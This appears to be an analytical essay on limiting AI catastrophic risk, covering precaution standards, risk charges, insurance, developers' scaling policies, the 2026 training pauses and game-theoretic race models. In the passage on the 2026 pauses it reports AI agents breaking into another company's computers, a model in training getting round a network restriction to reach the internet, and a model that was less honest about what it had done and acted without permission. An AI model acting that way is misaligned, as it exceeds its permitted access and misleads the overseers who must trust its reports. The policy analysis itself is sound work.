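Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* distinguishes three levels of precaution in American law. Efficient precaution stops when the next improvement would cost more than the harm it prevents. Feasible precaution reduces significant risks as far as possible without endangering the long-term health of the activity. The Clean Air Act applies this level to hazardous pollutants. The safe level leaves no significant risk of devastating injury, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 applies it to pesticide residues, with an extra margin for infants and children.

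Suppose a factory with 1,000 workers earns $20 million a year before paying for precautions, and the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

| Precaution | Extra cost per year | Expected deaths per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| Ventilation | $2 million | 0.4 |
| Sealed machines | $5 million | 0.1 |
| Remote handling | $30 million | 0.001 |

Ventilation is efficient because it costs $2 million and prevents deaths valued at $6 million. Sealed machines are inefficient because they cost $5 million and prevent deaths valued at only $3 million, but they are feasible because the factory can still make a profit. Remote handling would bankrupt the factory, so the safe-level standard would force it to close.

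Many American lawyers and economists consider precaution beyond the efficient level irrational. In the example, the $5 million for sealed machines prevents 0.3 deaths a year, while the same money might prevent 0.5 deaths elsewhere. Keating agrees that they would be right if welfare were the only value that mattered, but he rejects that assumption. A serious injury takes away abilities that people need whatever they want from life, and few benefits add as much to those abilities. Like Hansson, he also objects when some people bear a risk and others profit from it. On this view, the factory's workers have a claim on the factory even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

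Keating says that the safe level normally tolerates the least risk and the efficient level the most. A risk of extinction can change this order. Suppose the precautions that a developer can afford without going out of business leave a 1 per cent risk of extinction. A feasibility standard would let it release the system, while cost-benefit analysis would forbid the release unless the benefits were worth more than 80 million expected deaths. A feasibility standard assumes that the activity should continue, which is reasonable for a factory but is the point in dispute for a dangerous AI system.

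### What AI lacks

All of these limits depend on being able to estimate a risk. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence). A developer would therefore need about 300 harmless releases of similar systems to rule out a risk of 1 per cent per release, but it replaces its systems every few months. Testing whole aircraft can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion either. Engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of the parts and from how the parts are connected, which they understand. Nobody can yet break an AI model down into parts like these.

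OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar problem with biological weapons. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high, and longer laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

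Standards are also missing. An engineer can rate a metal rod for a certain load and temperature, and the rod fails if it bends too far under those conditions. Testers of an AI model look for known kinds of misbehaviour, but usually nobody has stated in advance what the model must never do or where people must not use it, so no test result counts as a failure. Some people in AI safety conclude that it is wrong to call such a model safe, or even partly safe, and that releasing it to the public without a standard makes it an unsafe product.

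A rod that meets a standard would carry the same load if nobody had written the standard. In the ordinary sense of the word, being safe is therefore different from being known to be safe, and a bad standard provides neither. On Möller's account, which counts uncertainty as a lack of safety, an untested rod is less safe than a tested one of equal strength. The difference hardly matters to a regulator, who can act only on what people know. Putting the untested rod in a bus would be reckless even if it later turned out to be strong enough.

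A standard for AI would also have to cover how a model is used, since a model, like Leveson's gun, can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to define what counts as good evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

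### Charging for risk

A government can charge people for the risk they create, instead of setting a limit, and let them decide whether to go ahead. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes this for research on dangerous pathogens. Funders find it hard to compare a small chance of a pandemic with the scientific value of an experiment. Under the proposal, they need only estimate the risk, convert it into a sum of money and add that to the cost of the project. The estimate can come from a central assessment, or from insurers if laboratories must by law buy liability insurance.

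Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, so a charge of $10 million per expected death would come to $1 billion a year. Hardly any project is worth that much. But if the researchers can use a weakened strain that is a hundred times less dangerous, the charge falls to $10 million a year, which gives them a reason to look for one. A limit on risk gives them no reason to reduce the risk further once they are below it.

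At the same rate, the example developer would owe $800 trillion, nearly seven years of the world's output. Since nobody could pay this, the charge would amount to a ban. If a developer could pay, it would be free to go ahead, and the money would protect people only if the government spent it on reducing the risk.

A government could instead wait for the harm and make the developer pay then, but the developer may not have enough money. Let *H* be the harm from a catastrophe, *K* what the developer owns, *x* what it spends on precautions and *p*(*x*) the probability of the catastrophe. Society would like it to minimise

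*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*,

but a developer that cares only about its own money minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *K*).

Suppose the catastrophe kills a million people, so that *H* is $10 trillion, and the developer is worth $1.3 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth shortly after it went public in November 2026. A precaution that lowers the probability by one percentage point is worth $100 billion to society but only $13 billion to the developer, which can lose no more than it is worth. If the precaution costs $30 billion, the developer will refuse to pay for it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it would owe. In the case of extinction, the developer would face no liability, because no court would survive to award damages.

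Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers whether insurance could correct this. Insurance normally makes people less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. An insurer can counteract that by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover those who ignore its conditions. It may also pay for safety research. Insurance reduces accidents overall only if these measures prevent more accidents than the reduced care causes. Trout, who works at a company that insures AI, thinks insurance could reduce catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI, but only with new laws, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. He suggests a law requiring developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. The law would also prevent a developer from insuring itself through its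 own subsidiary.

Insurance would help most with disasters that an insurer could pay for. An insurer with $100 billion could not cover a loss of $10 trillion, so it too would be judgment-proof, and it would never have to pay for extinction. Insurance would reduce the risk of extinction only where the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent extinction.

As a partial remedy, the lawyer Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If such accidents are a hundred times as likely as a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, adding $100 billion to the damages for each smaller accident would give the developer the right incentive in advance. But the remedy fails if the catastrophe comes first, and a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

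### Anthropic's pause commitment

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a limit that applied regardless of what rival companies did. The policy, first published in 2023, listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which implied that Anthropic had to pause training more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready.

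Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- One company's pause could make the world less safe. If others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.
- Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as in the case of biological weapons. This weakened the argument for other companies and governments to act, and governments had become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety.
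- A single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers currently impossible.

The first reason repeats the argument about the careless rival and depends on the same estimates of each company's risk and of how rivals would react. The second, ambiguity, seems a weaker reason for giving up a limit, because Anthropic says it introduced the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. The third is about feasibility in Keating's sense. Anthropic now promises what it can achieve while staying in business and recommends the rest to the whole industry. It did not weaken any safeguards already in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

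Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its safeguards are worse than those of competitors with such models, and all of those competitors can show that they have contained the risk. If Anthropic can't show that its model is safe and a competitor with poor safeguards is a month behind, neither commitment applies. People would most want a limit in this situation, but Anthropic thinks one could do harm here.

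For everything else, the policy relies on a trade-off. Anthropic regularly publishes reports explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it considers the industry's total risk high but goes ahead partly because other developers would impose the risk anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must then approve the report. These steps make a self-serving argument harder to hide, but they don't stop risks from adding up. If fifteen developers each added one percentage point of risk, each could honestly report that its own contribution looked small beside the other fourteen points.

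The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company may also pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic (2026) calls an earlier version of this wording a clarification, saying it had always been free to pause. But being free to pause is different from having promised to. In the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word.

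Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it chose to change the policy openly. The old rule therefore had some effect, because Anthropic had to explain why it gave the rule up. But Anthropic dropped the rule before it had stopped any model the company wanted to build.

### Adjusting to rivals and setting one's own criteria

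*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a model with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model with Critical capability, which could open up new routes, needs them during development as well. However, OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's.

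The clause makes most sense for misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards do little to stop him. The clause makes much less sense for accidents, because a rival's badly controlled system doesn't make OpenAI's own system any less likely to escape control. Weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add a separate risk. Even for misuse, the clause could lead several companies to lower their safeguards towards those of the most careless one, each staying slightly above it. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the clause may change.

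The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to state in advance when they will accept a catastrophic risk. They must define measurable levels of risk for their models, leave a safety margin and go ahead only if the risks meet their criteria for acceptability. Otherwise they must take further precautions, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. Signing the code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's rule is a limit, but it sets no common figure like Britain's 1 in 10,000. Each company proposes its own criteria, so two companies can accept different risks under the same code, and nobody divides a total permitted risk between them.

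### Safety cases and the pauses of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document the safety of every major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, before they continue it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risk. Several senior managers would review it, and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training would also stop automatically if nobody responded in time to a serious alarm.

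The proposal is a limit on going ahead without evidence. It puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't settle how much risk is too much. Giving several people a veto resembles aviation's ban on single points of failure, but they all work for the same company and read the same documents, so they may all make the same mistake. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It also uses several layers of protection so that a failure in one need not be disastrous, but a sufficiently capable model might get past all of them, just as a single fire can disable three safety valves.

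In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). One reason was early evidence that a model called Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity, for which the company's own framework requires safeguards during development. New monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. In September, a model in training got round a network restriction and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

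OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. This is weaker evidence than the pauses in training that a company will accept a loss for safety. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors by pausing training, and that it didn't know whether they applied comparable standards.

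Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using newly trained AI in research on future models. The company says no safety incident prompted the six-week delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants laws that limit the speed of development and require outside testing.

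All of these pauses were temporary, and the companies both imposed them on themselves and decided when to end them. The pauses show that a developer can hold back for weeks while its rivals continue, but not that it can do so for as long as a system remains unsafe.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed limits for every company. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards that restrict how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, and a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing one. In Trammell's model, a cap on capability keeps a developer from responding to better safety techniques by taking more risk, at least until the cap rises.

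OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. It suggests basing them mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore formally comply with the limits while its systems became more dangerous, and outsiders can't check even the figures OpenAI has published.

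## What changes in a model when stopping is an option

A company can pause training to delay a dangerous step, but many models of AI development leave out that choice. In these models, somebody always builds the AI, and only the amount of safety varies. Such a model can help decide how much to invest in safety before a release, but not whether to postpone or refuse the release, because it includes neither option.

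### Models in which somebody always builds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety slows the team down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's utility is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, and at *e* = 1 losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

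Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But its AI also becomes more dangerous by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

and every team chooses full safety if this is 1 or more. The table gives the probability of disaster for *μ* = 1, with two other assumptions about what the teams know.

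| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes to reduce it by having the winner donate part of its profits. If the teams value the donations as much as their own profits, a pledge of half the prize lowers enmity, *e*, from 1 to 0.5. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, this reduces the risk from 67 to 42 per cent.

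These remedies change how carefully the winner builds, but some team always wins. The model also has no term for the value of life without AI, which Trammell's *k* measures. With two teams, *e* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team has a one in two chance of winning and its AI has a one in two chance of working, so its expected utility is 0.25. Both teams would prefer an agreement not to build if life without AI were worth more than a quarter of a successful win. With five teams, the threshold falls to a twenty-fifth.

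Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models safety effort in more detail, as a share of a laboratory's computing power. The laboratory divides its computing power *K*, which doubles every six months, between capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), so that *x* + *s* + *i* = 1. Capability *F* runs from 0, when AI can automate software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. With Gan's baseline values, the model is

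- growth of capability = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)
- growth of safety knowledge = *σ* × *y*(*s*), where *y*(*s*) = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)
- hazard rate = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × growth of capability] × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. *φ* rises with *F* because more capable AI speeds up research. The functions *h* and *k* stand for state risk and transition risk, and safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion.

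Gan sets *σ* to 0.086116 a month when safety research gets 5 per cent of computing power. The hazard of a given system halves when *S* grows by ln 2, which takes 0.693 / 0.086, or about eight months. This time falls only slowly as the share rises, to about six months at 15 per cent and 2.9 months if the laboratory does nothing but safety research.

Gan bases the eight-month halving time on estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judged that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of losing control of AI, and that strict regulation would lower the risk to 40 per cent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. If such a pause lowered the risk only to 60 per cent, the same calculation would give a halving time of about 19 months.

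In Gan's model, a regulator can take computing power for safety from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it delays everything the finished AI would provide. Under the baseline assumptions, the regulator should take from customers, mainly because they get most of the computing power once capability research is over. Using a lot of computing power for safety at the start then lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent.

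### Models in which people choose the dangerous act

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let each player in a race choose between two actions, SAFE and UNSAFE. Winning takes *W* steps. An UNSAFE player moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has won. If the prize *B* is much larger than the payments along the way, two SAFE players each earn *B*/(2*W*) per step on average, and two UNSAFE players each earn (1 − *p*) × *sB*/(2*W*). Safety is therefore better for both when

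*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

An UNSAFE player also beats a SAFE one to the whole prize unless it has a setback. Players who imitate whoever is doing well therefore settle on safety only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these limits, the players would all do better if they were all careful, but they drift into carelessness, so regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, they are careful without regulation. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules make the players worse off.

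This last conclusion shouldn't be applied to extinction, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the players. By that measure, a 30 per cent risk of killing everyone would be acceptable in exchange for speed. They find the same limits when the players share the damage, but the measure still leaves out people outside the race. The players also can't decline to race, although SAFE development carries no risk.

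Jones does allow people to decline in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Society chooses the number of years *T* for which it runs a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by *g* and carries a risk *δ* of extinction, so society maximises

*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*)).

The best policy is to run the AI until a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* years of consumption, where *g* is the annual growth rate of consumption and *δ* is the annual risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six. If *g* is 10 per cent and *δ* is 1 per cent, people should run the AI until that value reaches ten. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, this takes 40 years, over which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. With a curvature of 2, the value of life rises much faster as people get richer, so they stop after four and a half years, with a total risk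 of 4 per cent.

If *δ* is 2 per cent, *g*/*δ* is five, and people should never switch the AI on. With logarithmic utility, the total risk they accept falls from 33 per cent at *δ* = 1 per cent to 10 per cent at 1.5 per cent and to zero at about 1.7 per cent. A more dangerous technology leads to a smaller total risk because people stop sooner, which can't happen in a model where they always build.

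In a second version, Jones assumes that switching on the AI carries a one-time risk and then permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. With a curvature of 2, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent. If the AI also halves the death rate, this rises to 29 per cent, because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people get richer. By the same formula, the example developer's release, which adds one percentage point of risk, would be acceptable if it permanently raised growth from 2 to about 2.6 per cent.

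But in this version people can only accept the AI now or reject it for ever. Suppose the risk is 4 per cent. With Jones's values and no change in the death rate, expected utility is worth 328 years of present consumption if people accept and 325 if they reject, so they should accept. Now suppose they can also wait, and that each year of safety work halves the risk. Waiting one year is worth 334 and waiting four years is worth 338, so either is better than accepting now.

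Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out both delay and investment in safety. Tom Houlden, who wrote the online summary *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model. An error initially caused his program to miss the best solutions. In August 2025 he reported that, in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Speed limits and risk ceilings

A laboratory can also slow down without stopping. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) holds the safety effort of three competing laboratories fixed and lets each choose how much computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at one laboratory ruins all three, but a laboratory that finishes early is likely to win a larger share of the market. When the laboratories race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that is best for all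 three, they take 69 months, and the risk is 4.1 per cent.

Gan also tries a rule that lets the laboratories race but makes each devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share. The risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. In this model, limiting the dangerous act reduces the risk far more than adding safety effort does. The result depends on assumptions that favour delay, since the danger ends when the laboratories finish and early safety knowledge protects all later systems. Without safety learning, going slower would mainly add months of exposure. The 18 months are also an input, because Gan adjusted the strength of competition until racing laboratories chose that speed. If one laboratory slows alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

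In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 1 per cent a month and to delay AI by at most 12 months. Without safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory must halve it about 5.8 times. Even if the laboratory does nothing but safety research, this takes 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises.

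With somewhat higher productivity, the laboratory can keep both by doing only safety research at first and then starting its original schedule. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. When productivity is just high enough for this plan, the total risk is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service.

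If research turns out to be less productive than expected, the regulator has to give up either the ceiling on the monthly hazard or the deadline. Fixing the laboratory's spending shares keeps the dates but lets the risk vary. Keeping the ceiling delays the dates, and the total risk can still grow large, because a hazard of 1 per cent a month for 30 months gives a 26 per cent risk overall.

### Whether competitors would stop on their own

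Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would slow down without regulation. Each firm chooses a speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, below one, whatever the firms do. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. At full speed, a firm's development raises its own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

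If the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant *λ*, the outcome depends on two limits:

- Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), both firms race, and permanent restraint isn't an equilibrium.
- Between this and (1 − *g*) × *α*, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety.
- Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

Let *α* be 10 per cent a year, *β* 6 per cent and *g* one half. If both firms slow to half speed, each gives up half of its 4 per cent net growth, so racing is more profitable than joint restraint when the hazard is below 2 per cent a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of 10 per cent, so it would slow down only if the hazard were above 5 per cent. Between 2 and 5 per cent, each firm will hold back if it expects the other to match its speed. Secrecy makes joint restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress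 gains a larger lead before its rival reacts.

The firms care only about their own profits and would race at a hazard of 1.9 per cent a year, which makes a catastrophe more likely than not within 37 years. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also considered the harm to others.

In that model, a pause doesn't make an existing system safe until the safety threshold catches up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that only further development is dangerous. A firm that stops can never resume, but it keeps its profits, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and trust each other to be rational, they stop no later than the point where further development adds less to profits, in percentage terms, than the hazard takes away.

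Firms that can stop may still stop very late. Suppose each year of development raises a firm's profits by 10 per cent, and the yearly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. The firms stop after ten years, when the cumulative risk has reached 39 per cent. A monopolist would stop at the same time in this example, so the firms stop late because they count only profits, not because they compete. If the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, they may never stop, and if they trust each other too little, disaster is certain.

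In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes instead that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter competitors at all. In a simplified version of the model, let *q* be the chance that a deployed AI causes a catastrophe, *D* the loss to each player if it does, and *V* the prize for deploying first. The first player to deploy expects (1 − *q*) × *V* − *q* × *D*, and the player who waits expects −*q* × *D*. The difference is (1 − *q*) × *V*, which doesn't depend on *D*.

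It cancels only because somebody deploys in either case. Suppose there is a chance *z* that nobody does if this player waits. Waiting then avoids part of the expected loss, and the player should wait if

*D* / *V* > (1 − *q*) / (*z* × *q*).

When *q* and *z* are both 10 per cent, a catastrophe has to be more than 90 times as bad as winning is good. Tan argues that once a race is under way, the opponent deploys by default, which amounts to setting *z* at zero. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can influence each other, so a higher hazard favours restraint.

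### Release now, later or never

The importance of the release date is easiest to see with a single developer. Suppose releasing an AI system today carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and each year of safety work halves that risk. Until the release, other dangers carry a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, and a successful release ends them. If the developer waits *t* years, the survival probability is

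0.995^*t* × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5^*t*).

The second column of the table gives the results. The other columns show the chance of surviving fifty years if the release only halves the other dangers or has no effect on them.

| Release after | Ends other dangers | Halves other dangers | Leaves other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 90.0% | 79.4% | 70.0% |
| 1 year | 94.5% | 83.6% | 73.9% |
| 2 years | 96.5% | 85.6% | 75.9% |
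| 4 years | 97.4% | 86.8% | 77.3% |
| 5 years | 97.2% | 86.9% | 77.6% |
| 7 years | 96.5% | 86.6% | 77.8% |
| 20 years | 90.5% | 83.9% | 77.8% |
| No release in 50 years | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

If the release ends the other dangers, the best wait is four years. The fourth year of safety work lowers the release risk by 0.625 percentage points, from 1.25 to 0.625 per cent, which is more than the 0.5 per cent risk of waiting that year. A fifth year would lower it by only 0.31 points, which is less than the risk of waiting.

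A model with a fixed release date covers only one row. If the date is a year away, the chance of survival is 94.5 per cent. Doubling the safety effort, so that a year of work cuts the risk by three quarters, raises this to 97.0 per cent. Waiting three more years at the original effort would do slightly better, so the case for more effort is weaker than it looks. If the developer doubled its effort and could also choose the date, it would release after two years, and the chance of survival would be 98.4 per cent.

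If a regulator forbids any release with a risk above 0.1 per cent, the developer has to wait seven years, and the chance of survival falls from 97.4 to 96.5 per cent. In a world of eight billion people, that means about 74 million more expected deaths. Survival falls because the ceiling limits the release risk but ignores the dangers that continue during the wait. If safety work halved the risk only once every ten years, the ceiling would delay the release for 67 years and leave a 71.4 per cent chance of survival, compared with 90.6 per cent for a release after six years.

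The ceiling is more attractive if the developer is overconfident. Suppose the developer believes that the risk halves every year, but it really halves every two years. The chance of survival is then 95.6 per cent with a release after four years and 95.7 per cent after seven, so the extra wait does not lower it.

Waiting also doesn't reduce the chance of survival if the release leaves the other dangers as they are. People face those dangers whenever the release happens, so waiting can only lower the total risk. Never releasing then gives the highest chance of survival, and only the other benefits of AI can justify a release. After seven years, the release risk is below 0.08 per cent, and with the values from Jones's second version, a permanent rise in consumption of only about 1 per cent would make up for it. If AI instead halves the other dangers, the best wait is five years.

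Waiting also risks letting a careless rival release first. Suppose that in each year before the developer's release there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival releases a system with a 10 per cent risk, and that either release, if it goes well, ends all the other dangers. The best wait then falls from four years to two, and the chance of survival falls from 97.4 to 95.2 per cent. Waiting two years is still much better than releasing at once, so a rival's existence doesn't by itself show that the developer should hurry.

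### When a safety budget describes a developer

The developer in these calculations wants to survive and chooses its release date accordingly. Redwood Research distinguishes two situations in which someone worried about AI risk might describe a developer as trading safety against usefulness. In one, the developer shares that person's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, e.g. because a competitor is a year behind. It will choose the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness they sacrifice. Even work on capabilities can increase its safety budget, because a developer with a larger lead needs less speed and can give up more of it.

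In the other situation, the developer cares less about the risk, but somebody can put pressure on it. The trade-off model still works if the pressure is direct bargaining. Suppose valuable employees threaten to leave, and the company agrees to changes that slow it down by up to 5 per cent. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick those that reduce the risk most within that limit. Because they work there, they can also check whether the company keeps its promise.

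The model fails when the company chooses measures to satisfy regulators or the public, because a larger budget may then barely reduce the risk. In such cases, Redwood Research recommends asking for particular actions and judging those actions partly by how easily outsiders can check them and who will support them.

A ceiling on risk would in principle lead to efficient choices, because the company would look for the cheapest way to meet it. But Redwood Research expects that in practice the company's risk assessment would be wrong. In the worked example, a company that understated its risk a hundredfold would report 0.1 per cent on the first day and could release the system at once. A rule about what the company does, such as a minimum wait or a ban on certain systems, is cruder, but outsiders can see whether the company obeys it.

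### What a modeller should state

The models disagree largely because they answer the following questions differently.

| Model | Can the players decide not to build? | What ends the danger? | Whose losses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | The first AI works | The teams' |
| Gan on computing power | No, they can only delay | Finishing | Everyone's |
| Han and colleagues | No, but they can build safely | The end of the race | The players' |
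| Jones | Yes | Switching the AI off, or surviving the single risk | Everyone's |
| Gan on competing laboratories | No, they can only go slower | Finishing | The laboratories' |
| Fudenberg and Koh on pacing | Yes, for as long as they like | Safety catches up | The firms' |
| Fudenberg and Koh on stopping | Yes, permanently | Both firms stop | The firms' |
| Tan | They can wait, but a rival deploys | A deployment that works | The players' |

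A modeller should state these answers next to the main result. The modeller should also make clear what happens to other dangers after a release, how likely somebody else is to go ahead if one developer refrains, and what period the survival probability covers. Chosen or fitted numbers, such as Gan's 18 months and eight months, should be labelled to distinguish them from results. Where possible, the modeller should solve the model again with delay and refusal among the options. If the answer changes, the original advice applies only to people who can neither delay nor refuse.

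A recommendation should be stated with its conditions. Gan compared policies that finish within 30 months and keep customers' losses below a fixed limit. The best of them leave a risk of catastrophe of about 50 per cent, which is close to the lowest risk he found under those conditions. Someone who hears only the figure may conclude that nothing safer is possible. The figure also doesn't show that anyone should accept the conditions.
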